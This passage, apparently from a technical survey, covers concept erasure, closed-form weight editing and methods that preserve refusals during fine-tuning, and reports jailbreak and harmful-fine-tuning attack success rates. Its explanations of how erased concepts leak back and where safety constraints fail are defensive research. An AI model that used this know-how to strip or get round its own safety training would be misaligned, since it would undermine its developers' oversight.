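Suppose the internal vector is a single number, equal to −1 or 1 for cooking questions and −3 or 3 for lock questions, with positive and negative values equally common in both cases. Both averages are zero, so the concept is linearly guarded. LEACE would leave these numbers unchanged because it has no covariance to remove. But checking whether the absolute value is above 2 identifies every lock question.

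A small neural network can compute this test using the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The sum ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(−x − 2) is 0 at −1 and 1, and 1 at −3 and 3. A transformer's MLP layers apply ReLU or a similar function, so two neurons in the next layer could make the guarded concept readable by a linear predictor again. Concept scrubbing would erase this new linear information at the following layer, but the model may already have used it by then. Proving that a skill is gone from a model's behaviour requires other methods, which a later section covers.

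Even a linear classifier trained on guarded vectors can leak the guarded concept when it has to pick an answer. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) studies this setting and gives a positive result for classifiers with two possible answers. Suppose linear classifiers that give only a thresholded output can extract at most a small amount of information about a concept from the guarded vectors. Then they can extract no more than that amount from the answers of a two-way linear classifier trained on those vectors.

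This premise is stricter than LEACE's guardedness, which doesn't limit the accuracy of a cut-off such as "x is above 2". Ravfogel and colleagues therefore also define guardedness by accuracy. If the two classes are equally common and no linear classifier beats chance by more than ε, the rates at which any two-way linear classifier gives each answer differ between the classes by at most 4ε, summed over the two answers.

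With more than two possible answers, the protection can fail completely. Suppose lock questions lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and cooking questions at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both topics then average to zero. A classifier with four labels, one for each point, can still tell the topics apart using scores that are linear in the vector. It picks the label with the highest score, which is a nonlinear step, and that label identifies the point and therefore the topic. Ravfogel and colleagues note that earlier work had expected a language model's final linear layer to be unable to recover erased information, but that layer may be able to, because it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

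They tested this on BERT vectors for short biographies, after using RLACE to remove gender. Classifiers with four to eight labels recovered the gender information almost completely. This is a worst case, since these classifiers were trained to reveal gender through their labels. Classifiers trained to tell two professions apart leaked much less.

### New data and subgroups

LEACE equalises the averages of the examples it was fitted on. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* measures how much protection carries over to new examples, using four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The score is the probability that an attacker ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so 0.5 is chance. On the fitting data, a linear attacker scored exactly 0.5. On new faces, linear attackers scored between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the vision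 model, and attackers using small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

The linear leak comes from estimating the covariance on a finite sample. When the original signal is strong, the squared gap remaining between the averages (measured after whitening) is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. More data therefore shrinks this leak, but not the nonlinear one.

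More data also doesn't help if the population changes. The eraser that mapped (a, a + z) to (a, a) was fitted when long prompts were equally common in both classes. Suppose that three quarters of lock questions are later long, compared with a quarter of the others. The erased vectors now average (0.5, 0.5) for lock questions and (−0.5, −0.5) for the rest, so the concept is no longer guarded even though the weights haven't changed.

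A concept that is guarded over a whole population can also remain detectable within parts of it. Suppose a score should detect a collapsed lung, and an eraser should hide whether the patient has had a chest tube. If 80% of patients with a tube and 20% of those without have a collapsed lung, and a collapsed lung adds 1 to the score, the eraser has to lower the scores of patients with a tube by 0.6 relative to those without to give both groups the same average. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the lower scores then identify those who had a tube.

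*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that this conflict arises whenever the concept is associated with the task. An eraser then cannot guard the concept both overall and within each task group while keeping a linear signal for the task. On 19,237 chest X-rays, an attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.771 at detecting chest tubes after LEACE, down from 0.870. LEACE also lowered a linear detector's score for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant of LEACE that equalises averages within each diagnosis left the attacker's score about the same (0.767) but kept the detector's at 0.865.

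The biography data show a similar effect. *LEACE* measures how much a profession classifier's accuracy differs between men and women in the same job. Erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised it to 0.158. Equal averages for men and women across all biographies don't guarantee that a classifier will treat male and female nurses equally.

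### What perfect erasure would take

An eraser stops every possible reader only if the erased vector is statistically independent of the concept. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), this condition is written I(Z; A) = 0, where Z is now the erased vector, A is the concept and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. A constant vector would meet the condition but be useless, so the paper's question is how much information about the original vector X an eraser can keep.

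An eraser that removes all information about a concept A from a vector X can keep at most H(X|A) of the information about X, which is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. It reaches this limit when the erased vector and the concept together determine the original. Suppose there are four equally likely vectors, two for lock questions and two for cooking questions. They carry two bits of information, one of which is the topic. An eraser can pair each lock vector with a different cooking vector and map both to the same output, which removes the topic and keeps the other bit.

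This works because the two classes have the same probabilities up to relabelling. If the lock vectors had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 within their class, and the cooking vectors 0.5 and 0.5, no one-to-one matching would make the classes look alike. The eraser would have to send some inputs to random outputs, losing more information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* assumes a finite number of possible vectors, more vectors than classes, and no vector in two classes. It hypothesizes that matching probabilities are the condition for reaching the limit.

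Its method achieved the limit on synthetic data with matching classes. On the same kind of data, LEACE kept much of the useful information but left the concept recoverable, as expected, since it guarantees only linear protection. The probabilities are unknown for real text embeddings, so the experiments estimate them from samples, and the exact guarantee no longer applies.

Other nonlinear methods face similar conditions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives two sufficient conditions for an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it: the compressed vector is independent of the concept, and that vector plus the concept reconstructs the input exactly. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports full erasure on BERT vectors, which earlier methods did not achieve, and tracks how much useful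 information is lost during erasure. *LEACE* conjectures that erasing a concept against all nonlinear readers without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arise. In the worst case, a vector could contain the concept in encrypted form.

Perfectly erasing a concept from one vector is also not enough if the model can combine that vector with others. Suppose the concept is the result of a fair coin flip, and the erased vector records only whether it matches a second, independent flip. The vector is independent of the first flip, but combining it with the second flip gives the first. In a transformer, another token's vector could supply the second flip.

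If an edit removed all information about the topic from everything the later layers read, the model's replies to lock questions would follow the same distribution as its replies to other questions. The model could then neither answer nor refuse lock questions selectively, so a developer who wants it to refuse them needs it to keep recognising the topic.

### Erasing objects from image generators

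Closed-form erasure is also popular for image generators, usually to stop them from drawing a named object or imitating an artist. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the matrices through which the prompt enters the generator. The target output for an unwanted concept is that of a harmless substitute, such as "box" for "cassette player", and the target for a concept to be kept is its original output. UCE then minimises the total squared error against these targets, much as MEMIT does.

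*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that this optimum can damage the concepts it was meant to keep. With one target c, UCE's update is RcᵀN⁻¹, where R is the requested change and N is the sum of vvᵀ over the target and all preserved embeddings v. A preserved embedding p therefore moves by |cᵀN⁻¹p| / cᵀN⁻¹c times as much as the target. If the target is (0.6, 0.8) and the preserved embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the optimum spreads the error over all three, so the target moves by only 50% of the requested change and the preserved embeddings move by 30% and 40% of the requested change.

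The damage in this example occurs because the target is a combination of the preserved embeddings. If all the embeddings were linearly independent, least squares could satisfy every request exactly.

Zhang and colleagues use two projections instead. The first projects the target onto the span of some safe concepts to get the substitute, which tends to make the update smaller. The second confines the update to the null space of the preserved embeddings, as AlphaEdit does for facts. This would make the edit in the example impossible, because the two preserved embeddings leave no null space. With many preserved concepts, the method can protect only the most heavily used directions. A preserved embedding then moves by at most the spectral norm of the update times the largest singular value among the unprotected directions.

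Tests of the method covered ten objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used an image classifier to check whether each object still appeared. In the main experiments, each object had a single substitute, suggested by ChatGPT, so the results mostly concern the second projection.

| Method | Target still recognised | Loss of accuracy on the other nine objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 85.9% | – |
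| ESD (fine-tuning) | 7.2% | 19.5 points |
| AGE (adversarial training) | 9.6% | 5.6 points |
| ConceptPrune (removing neurons) | 5.7% | 32.5 points |
| UCE (closed form) | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
| Double projections (closed form) | 0.8% | 2.4 points |

UCE erases objects less completely than double projections largely because its code edits only the last word of a name. For "golf ball", it replaced "ball" and left "golf", and the classifier still recognised golf balls in 56% of images. Cassette players had the same problem. On the other eight objects, the remaining recognition rates average 1.25% for UCE and 0.75% for double projections. The difference in preservation is more robust, with UCE losing 5.0 points and double projections losing 1.9.

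The second projection is exact, yet the edit still degraded the other objects. Zhang and colleagues explain that the proof covers only the embedding of a word on its own. Before that embedding reaches the edited matrix, the text encoder adds a vector for the word's position in the prompt, then mixes in information from neighbouring words through attention. The update is not guaranteed to be zero on the resulting input.

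For FLUX, a newer image generator, they therefore edited the embedding layer, which comes before both steps. Recognition of the target object fell from 90.6% to 1.0%, compared with 23.9% under UCE, and recognition of other objects fell by 0.6 points, compared with 2.2 points under UCE. An edit to this layer can preserve the model's output exactly, given the same random seed, but only if the update is zero on every token of the prompt. There is no such guarantee that the concept is removed. A prompt that describes a cassette player without naming it uses other embeddings, and the proof doesn't cover what the model generates in response.

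## Could gradient fine-tuning carry the same guarantees?

AlphaEdit leaves a layer's outputs for protected keys unchanged because its update maps those keys to zero. Gradient descent can also produce updates with this property, and for a single linear layer it can reach the same update as AlphaEdit's closed-form solution.

### One layer, squared error

Let the loss be half the squared distance between the layer's output for the edited key k\* and the wanted value v\*. Training starts from the original weights, so the weight change Δ starts at zero. Let e = R − Δk\* be the part of the requested change still missing. The gradient of the loss is −ek\*ᵀ, so a step of size η adds ηek\*ᵀ to Δ. Every row of Δ therefore remains a multiple of k\*, or a linear combination of the edited keys if there are several.

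Many updates produce the wanted values exactly, but only one has rows that are linear combinations of the edited keys. If there were two such updates, their difference would map every edited key to zero, so its rows would be orthogonal to the keys. Those rows would also be linear combinations of the keys, so they would have to be zero, and the two updates would be the same. This update is also the smallest that produces the wanted values, because any other consists of this update plus a nonzero part orthogonal to the keys, which increases its size.

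*On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) states these facts as lemmas and concludes that gradient descent from zero, if it converges, reaches the minimum-norm solution. For it to converge, the step size must be below 2 divided by the squared spectral norm of the matrix of keys, according to *Iterative regularization for low complexity regularizers* (2022). *Direction Matters* (2020) points out that the gradient from any single example also lies in the span of the keys. Training on a few examples at a time, in any order, therefore leads to the same solution.

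In the two-dimensional example, the edited key (0.6, 0.8) has length one and needs the change R = (−0.6, 0.2). A single gradient step of size 1 gives exactly Rk\*ᵀ, the smallest update. If each gradient is instead multiplied on the right by C⁻¹, with C = diag(9, 1), Δ converges to ROME's update, and each step shrinks the part of R still missing to 32% of its previous size. MEMIT's objective has a single minimum whenever C₀ is invertible, so gradient descent with small enough steps finds it from any starting point.

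A preservation constraint changes only the direction of the steps. The projector P sets the first coordinate of every row to zero, so a step of size 1 adds e(0, 0.8) instead of e(0.6, 0.8). This removes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the error in the output for the edited key, leaving 0.36.

| Steps | Second column of Δ | Share of requested change | Shift at protected key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.480, 0.160) | 64.0% | 0 |
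| 2 | (−0.653, 0.218) | 87.0% | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.715, 0.238) | 95.3% | 0 |
| 10 | (−0.750, 0.250) | 99.996% | 0 |
| Formula | (−0.75, 0.25) | 100% | 0 |

After ten steps, about 0.00004 of the error remains. No step changes the output for the protected key, because any matrix multiplied by P maps that key to zero. This holds for any loss, training examples, example order, and stopping time. Preservation therefore depends on the constraint, not on solving for the edit in closed form.

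The whole-model theorem also applies to fine-tuning. If the updates meet its condition for a prompt at every step, the next-token probabilities for that prompt stay the same throughout training. The argument also works for any other weight matrix whose update gives zero when applied to that matrix's inputs.

Ordinary training software can break the constraint. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each entry of the gradient separately. If the protected key is (1, 2), a projected gradient might have the row (2, −1), whose dot product with the key is zero. Adam's first step makes both entries the same size, which turns the row into (1, −1) and the dot product into −1. The software must therefore project after the rescaling. It must also switch off weight decay, which shrinks all the weights at each step and so changes the outputs for protected keys.

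### Constraints during training

Researchers in continual learning, who train a network on new tasks without losing old ones, used projected gradients before AlphaEdit appeared. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) shows that AlphaEdit and Adam-NSCL, a gradient method from 2021, approximately solve the same problem of lowering the edit loss while keeping the update in the null space of a set of keys. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses orthogonal gradient projection to reduce capability loss during safety training.

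*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardSpace, a method that uses a projector to protect refusals during later fine-tuning. It constrains a trained adapter so that the model's activations on harmful prompts stay unchanged. The protected keys thus come from the kind of prompt that a safety developer cares about.

CrispEdit, the method that Ikram and colleagues propose, allows updates in more directions. It removes from each gradient the directions in which the model's loss on a set of reference examples curves most sharply. They prove that, for a given layer, every update in the null space of the keys has zero curvature. Some updates outside that null space also have zero curvature. For example, if later layers don't use the second number in a layer's output, an update that changes only that number has no effect on the loss, even though it isn't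 in the null space of the keys.

This extra freedom weakens the guarantee. An update of any size in the keys' null space preserves the layer's outputs, but low curvature limits the effect of only small updates. In a test on a small image classifier, Ikram and colleagues recomputed the permitted directions whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%.

They also compared methods on 3,000 factual edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct. The edited models wrote free answers, which another language model judged.

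| Method | How it finds the update | Edited questions answered correctly | Maths problems solved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 2.1% | 73.5% | – |
| AlphaEdit | Formula, null space of keys | 70.1% | 45.5% | 7 h 19 min |
| Adam-NSCL | Training, null space of keys | 16.6% | 39.5% | 29 min |
| Fine-tuning | Training, no projection | 46.8% | 50.0% | 5 min |
| Fine-tuning of one tuned layer | Training, no projection | 69.5% | 75.5% | 22 min |
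| CrispEdit | Training, low curvature | 80.5% | 76.0% | 4 min |

AlphaEdit and Adam-NSCL nominally impose the same constraint, yet maths performance dropped sharply with both. Ikram and colleagues explain that AlphaEdit needs a loose threshold to fit in the edits, so its "null space" includes directions that the model uses. Fine-tuning one well-chosen layer kept the maths score without any projection, so a method can do well on such a test without a preservation guarantee.

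Fine-tuning can also limit the size of Δ. After each step, the software measures Δ and scales it down if it exceeds the limit. The constrained update in the worked example has size 0.79. With a limit of 0.5, training converges to 63% of that update, which changes the layer's output by at most 0.5 for any input of length one. A penalty in the loss is weaker than a fixed limit, because a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. *AsFT* uses a penalty to discourage updates orthogonal to the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model.

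### Correcting an update after training

A developer can instead train without constraints and then correct the finished update with a formula. *Safe LoRA*, a method from 2024, begins with the difference between an aligned model and an unaligned one, usually the chat and base versions of the same model:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

The exact projector onto V's output directions is Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. For each layer, the method measures the cosine similarity between the LoRA update Δ and ĈΔ. If the similarity falls below a threshold, the method replaces Δ with ĈΔ.

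If V is square and has an inverse, Ĉ is the identity matrix and leaves every update unchanged, so the method relies on V spanning only some directions. The main experiments instead use C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which is about 250 times as fast to compute. Here ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. C is not a true projector. For example, if V is a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 0.3 and 0.1, Ĉ changes nothing, but C shrinks an update's first row to 28% of its size and its second to 3%. In general, C multiplies the size of an update by at most the spectral norm of V, so it shrinks every update if that norm is below 1.

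*Safe LoRA* reports tests on Llama 2 7B Chat after training on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate, measured as the share of harmful requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase, was 95.76% with ordinary LoRA and 3.03% after the correction. The original model also scored 3.03%, so setting the update to zero would have given the same rate.

A test that mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries is more informative. Correcting about 11% of the layers cut attack success from 45.45% to 8.79%. The summarisation score fell only from 50.66% to 49.79%, and the original model scored 34%.

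Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, shrink parts of the update by different amounts. They keep only enough of V's main directions to account for 95% of its squared size. Let P_L project onto the main output directions and P_R onto the main input directions. These projectors split the update into four blocks:

- P_LΔP_R, which lies in the main directions on both sides
- P_LΔ(I − P_R) and (I − P_L)ΔP_R, which lie in them on one side only
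- (I − P_L)Δ(I − P_R), which lies outside them on both sides

The method leaves P_LΔP_R alone and multiplies each of the other blocks by 1/(1 + λ), where

λ = E / (E_LR + 0.05E_total).

E is the sum of squared entries in the block being shrunk, E_LR is the same sum for P_LΔP_R, and E_total is the sum for the whole update. If the four blocks, in the order listed, have sums of 4, 1, 1 and 4, each mixed block keeps 82% of its size and the last block keeps 53%.

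Marchenko Breneur and colleagues prove that, for given values of λ, the result is the unique minimiser of the squared distance from the trained update plus λ times the squared size of each penalised block. Under the formula, λ never exceeds 20, so at least 1/21 of every block remains, even if that block causes all the harm. A final step reduces the result to the LoRA's original rank, and this can change even P_LΔP_R.

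In their experiments, 1,000 of the 20,000 training examples were unsafe. The utility score measures how well the model follows instructions with several constraints.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: attack success | Llama 3.2 3B: utility | Gemma 3 4B: attack success | Gemma 3 4B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.69% | 73.57% | 2.50% | 76.50% |
| LoRA | 60.58% | 82.96% | 48.85% | 84.42% |
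| Safe LoRA | 62.12% | 80.89% | 4.04% | 85.06% |
| CSULoRA | 1.73% | 79.20% | 1.35% | 85.78% |

With the same threshold for both models, Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but failed on Llama. The experiments used a single random seed and detected refusals by their wording. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues say that CSULoRA does not formally guarantee safe behaviour. Their theorem supports only the claim that the correction to the update is optimal for its objective.

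### What ordinary fine-tuning lacks

Without constraints like these, the outcome of fine-tuning depends on details of the training run. One such detail is the starting point, which matters because the loss isn't convex. Suppose a layer has one output, and a rank-one LoRA update BA must add 1 to that output for the key (0, 1). B starts at 0, as is usual. If A starts at (0, 0.96), training with very small steps ends with the update (0, 1). If A starts at (1, 0.96), it ends with (0.8, 1), which also changes the output for the key (1, 0) by 0.8. The training key's first entry is 0, so A's first entry gets no gradient, and its random starting value remains in the product BA.

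*Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) proves that gradient flow reaches the minimum-norm solution in two-layer linear networks, but only under conditions on the starting weights. For nonlinear networks, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) proves that gradient descent on a linear approximation of the network around its starting weights finds the solution closest to those weights. The approximation can become inaccurate as training moves the weights away from their starting values.

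The order of the data can greatly affect the result of fine-tuning. In the comparison by Ikram and colleagues, a model with plain fine-tuning answered 46.8% of the edited questions correctly when trained on all the edits together, but only 3.6% when trained on them in sequence. A closed-form batch edit depends only on sums over its keys, so order within the batch has no effect.

Safety also depends on when training stops. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) study how harmless fine-tuning can damage safety even if its first steps avoid the weights that matter for it. Suppose x is a weight for the new task, y is a weight that controls refusals, and the fine-tuning loss is ½(1 − x)² − xy. At the starting point (0, 0), the slope along y is zero. After a short training time t, x has grown to about t, which creates a slope along y, and y has moved to about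 t²/2. If the harm to refusals is proportional to y², it grows as t⁴, so doubling the length of a short training run multiplies the harm by about 16.

Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form for early training under three conditions:

- Only a few weight directions matter much for safety.
- The first gradient almost avoids those directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes training into them.

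They found evidence of the low-dimensional structure in real models, but describe the second-order calculation that the curvature condition requires as too expensive.

They also argue that null-space projection addresses only an "initial snapshot". But removing y from every gradient in the example would keep y at exactly zero, and their theorem doesn't cover this kind of training. Their objection is stronger against constraints based on curvature, because the sensitive directions can change as the weights move. If every trained matrix obeys a constraint on its keys, the keys for protected prompts never change, so this problem doesn't arise.

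Fine-tuning usually changes many matrices. Constraining only some of them isn't enough to give the same guarantees, because an unconstrained change to an earlier layer alters the keys that later layers receive.

Choosing harmless training data doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will preserve safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) compares random subsets of a harmless dataset with subsets whose gradients conflict most or least with safety. Fine-tuning on each of the three kinds of subset damaged safety to a similar degree. More importantly, ordinary fine-tuning doesn't specify in advance a set of inputs on which the model must stay the same, so there is no preservation claim to prove.

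### What the formula adds and gives up

For fixed keys and target values, the formula gives a single answer that is exactly optimal for its objective. The calculation doesn't depend on a random seed or stopping time, and an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the update with little compute.

The formula also handles similar keys well. Suppose an editor wants different values for the keys (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The formula solves for both keys in a single calculation. Because the keys differ so little, gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 needs about 1,840 steps to reduce the slowest-shrinking part of the error to 1% of its starting size.

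These advantages apply only to the final calculation. AlphaEdit took more than seven hours in the comparison above, probably because most of the work is finding the target values by gradient search. That search can also give different targets under different settings, so the formula's answer is unique only for a given set of targets.

Closed-form edits have a formula because the squared error of one linear layer is quadratic in the weight change Δ, so setting the gradient to zero gives a linear equation. The probability that a model refuses a request isn't quadratic in Δ, because it depends on later layers and on every token of the reply. A closed-form method must therefore optimise for a target vector at one layer instead. Projected training can optimise the refusal probability directly while satisfying the same preservation constraint.

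### Does safety occupy its own part of the weights?

A constraint on keys requires a list of inputs, but no theory of where a model stores its safety training. Safe LoRA and CSULoRA, by contrast, assume that the difference between aligned and unaligned weights identifies directions that matter for safety. Other methods freeze weights or neurons that appear responsible for refusals.

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether four such methods find the same "safety region" when given different sets of harmful prompts. The methods select individual weights, neurons, LoRA weights and whole layers, respectively. The researchers ran each of the first three on ten datasets and measured overlap as the number of components selected in all ten runs divided by the number selected in at least one. Most overlaps were between 0.28 and 0.72,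 and one was 0.01. They could not fully reproduce the layer method.

This measure is strict. If each of ten runs selects the same 90 weights plus 10 that no other run selects, any two runs share 82% of their combined selection, but the score for all ten is only 0.47. Random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common, so even a score of 0.28 suggests that the runs share a core set of weights.

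However, much of that core may not be specific to safety. When Li and colleagues removed neurons that were also important for harmless prompts, the score for the neuron method on Llama 2 7B fell from 0.62 to 0.16. The score also depended on where the prompts came from. Nine of the ten datasets shared a source. On Llama 3 8B, adding one of these nine last lowered the score by 3.3%, while adding the dataset from the other source last lowered it by 23.7%. A developer who freezes the region found with one dataset may therefore miss weights that matter for other harmful requests.

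Li and colleagues also report conflicting evidence about freezing. Two earlier papers found that freezing preserved safety during fine-tuning, and another found that it did not stop fine-tuning attacks. Li and colleagues describe their own study as a diagnosis of inconsistency, and it doesn't refute the methods' successes in particular settings.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the assumption behind Safe LoRA more directly. They fine-tuned models on harmful data and found that keeping only the part of the update in the main directions of V made the models more harmful than keeping an equally large part in random directions. The same directions also made useful updates more effective. When they removed these directions from an update trained on a mixture of maths and harmful examples, harmfulness and maths performance fell together.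 This suggests that any change in the main directions of V has a large effect, and that Safe LoRA may work partly by shrinking updates.

Some evidence also suggests that safety training has a simple structure. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) finds that gradients from different refusal examples lie mostly in a few shared directions, which a single example nearly spans. But changing the weights along even a few directions can affect many other abilities. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* suggests that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it. If so, a safety region identified before fine-tuning could be out of date afterwards.

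*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier methods looked for safety in individual weights, which mix it with other functions, and that a change of basis might separate them. Its method, WSR-Tune, runs harmful prompts and refusals through the model and collects each layer's input vectors as the columns of a matrix H. It then computes the eigenvectors of HHᵀ, makes them the columns of a matrix U, and rewrites the layer's weight matrix W as WU. It freezes the 10% of entries in WU to which the loss on refusals is most sensitive and trains the rest.

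On a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B, average attack success after fine-tuning was 53.84% with nothing frozen, 18.43% with half of the original weights frozen and 14.67% with WSR-Tune. Another experiment, on Llama 2 7B Chat, separates the effect of the new coordinates from that of choosing sensitive entries:

| Method | Attack success | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 20.78% | 41.17% |
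| Freezing sensitive entries, original coordinates | 9.17% | 40.41% |
| Freezing sensitive entries, new coordinates (WSR-Tune) | 6.90% | 38.99% |

Most of the improvement came from choosing which entries to freeze. The new coordinates reduced attack success by a further 2.3 points but also lowered maths accuracy by 1.4 points.

These results are empirical, but a stricter version of WSR-Tune would have a provable guarantee. HHᵀ is the same kind of matrix AlphaEdit uses to compute its null space, but with keys taken from refusals. If training changed only the columns of WU that correspond to zero eigenvalues, the update would map every column of H to zero, and the layer's outputs on those refusals would be unchanged. WSR-Tune instead freezes individual entries and lets training change others in the same columns, which leaves more room for the new task but gives up the guarantee.

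## How well do closed-form safety edits work compared with training?

Training can satisfy the same constraints as a formula, so the case for closed-form safety edits also depends on how well they work. Published formulas aim to make a model less toxic, more likely to refuse, or less likely to lie when told to. Each comes with exact calculations about the weights, and most come with a theorem or a bound. None of these proofs covers what the edited model writes, so the evidence on safety comes from tests. Only some of those tests include a fine-tuned model for comparison.

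### Finding the directions to remove

A projection edit requires first finding a direction to remove. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) present ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which estimates several directions from pairs of sentences, one ordinary and one containing toxic text such as insults or obscenities. In each layer, ProFS subtracts the ordinary sentence's internal vector from the toxic one's and makes the differences the rows of a matrix T. It then removes from every row the component along μ, the average vector of the ordinary sentences, which mostly reflects common words and punctuation. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of T finds the directions that account for most of what remains. If P projects onto the first k of these directions, the edit replaces the layer's second MLP matrix W with (I − P)W.

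This is the projection edit with complete removal, applied to k directions at once. Uppaal and colleagues also bound how far these directions can be from the true toxic ones, assuming that the internal vectors follow a simple statistical model:

toxic sentence: x⁺ = a⁺μ + Bf + Hh + noise

ordinary sentence: x⁻ = a⁻μ + Hh + noise

The columns of B are toxic directions and the columns of H are directions for context, such as topic. The vectors f and h give the strength of each direction in a particular pair. Both sentences in a pair have the same context term, so subtraction cancels it. Let B\* be B after the removal of μ, let F be the matrix whose rows are the vectors f, and let G be the remaining noise. Then

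‖P − P_B\*‖ ≤ C‖G‖ / σ_k(FB\*ᵀ)

where P_B\* projects onto the columns of B\*, ‖·‖ is the spectral norm, σ_k is the k-th largest singular value and C is a constant that depends on k. The estimate is good if the noise is small compared with the weakest toxic signal, and exact if there is no noise. For one toxic direction and independent random noise, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√D, where N is the number of pairs and D the number of dimensions. Adding pairs therefore improves the bound only up to a point.

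The assumption that context cancels doesn't fully hold. In GPT-2 medium, the first two directions that Uppaal and colleagues found correspond to swear words, but the fourth corresponds to words such as "nation" and "globalization". They therefore remove only two directions from this model, compared with ten from larger ones. Even if the theoretical model held exactly, the bound would show only that ProFS had found the toxic directions, not that removing them stops the language model from writing toxic text.

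ProFS is also robust to some wrong labels. The SVD's directions depend only on TᵀT, which is the sum of ttᵀ over the rows t of T. Swapping a pair's labels turns t into −t, which leaves ttᵀ unchanged. For example, (1, 2) and (−1, −2) both give the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). The SVD therefore finds the same differences between the two sentences in a pair regardless of which one is labelled toxic. Mislabelled pairs can affect the edit only through μ, which changes little because the two kinds of sentence have almost the same average direction.

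### Adding a push towards refusal

ROSI (Rank-One Safety Injection), the rank-one safety update from *Turning the Spell Around*, adds something to the output instead of removing it. It changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

W′ = W + a s w̄ᵀ

where a is a positive strength and w̄ is the average row of W. The vector s has length one and points from the average internal vector for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones. For an input x, the output changes by a s(w̄ᵀx). Since sᵀs = 1, its component along s changes by exactly a(w̄ᵀx), and components orthogonal to s don't change.

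Each entry of the original output Wx is the product of one row of W with x, so w̄ᵀx is the average of those entries, and it can be negative. ROSI therefore pushes towards refusal when this average is positive and away from refusal when it is negative. The formula does not link the sign to whether a prompt is harmful. For example, if W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), w̄ is (1, 2). The input (1, 0) gives the output (2, 0), whose average is 1, so the component along s rises by a. The input (1, −1) gives (1, −3), whose average is −1, so the component falls by a.

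No theorem covers the method's effect on refusals, but the method increased them in all nine safety-trained models tested. The table shows five of these models before and after the edit. The last column gives the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
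| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 14.8% → 1.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 91.8% → 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8% → 100.0% | 100.0% → 99.0% | 90.7% → 36.7% |
| Yi 6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 89.4% → 44.6% |

Scores on general knowledge and reasoning mostly changed by less than a point, though Qwen2.5 0.5B lost 4.4 points on a test of yes/no questions. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions, so the results don't show how often the edited models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

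Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a formula that depends more closely on what each part of the model already does. They edit individual attention heads and MLP neurons. For a component with weights W and a refusal direction v of length one, the update is

ΔW = λ v kᵀ, with k = Wᵀv / ‖Wᵀv‖.

Substituting k gives ΔW = c vvᵀW, where c = λ/‖Wᵀv‖. This has the same form as the edit that weakens a layer's output along one direction, but with a = −c, so it multiplies the component's output along v by 1 + c for every input.

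The strength λ depends on g, the cosine of the angle between v and the component's output for its average input:

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)).

With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, the edit leaves components unchanged if their g lies between −0.16 and 0.16. A component with g = 0.2 gets λ = 1, and one with g = −0.2 gets λ = −1. The edit thus amplifies components that usually write towards refusal and weakens or reverses those that usually write against it. So at every component it changes, it moves the output for the average input towards refusal. ROSI's formula doesn't guarantee this. Under both methods, the output for an individual input can still move away from refusal.

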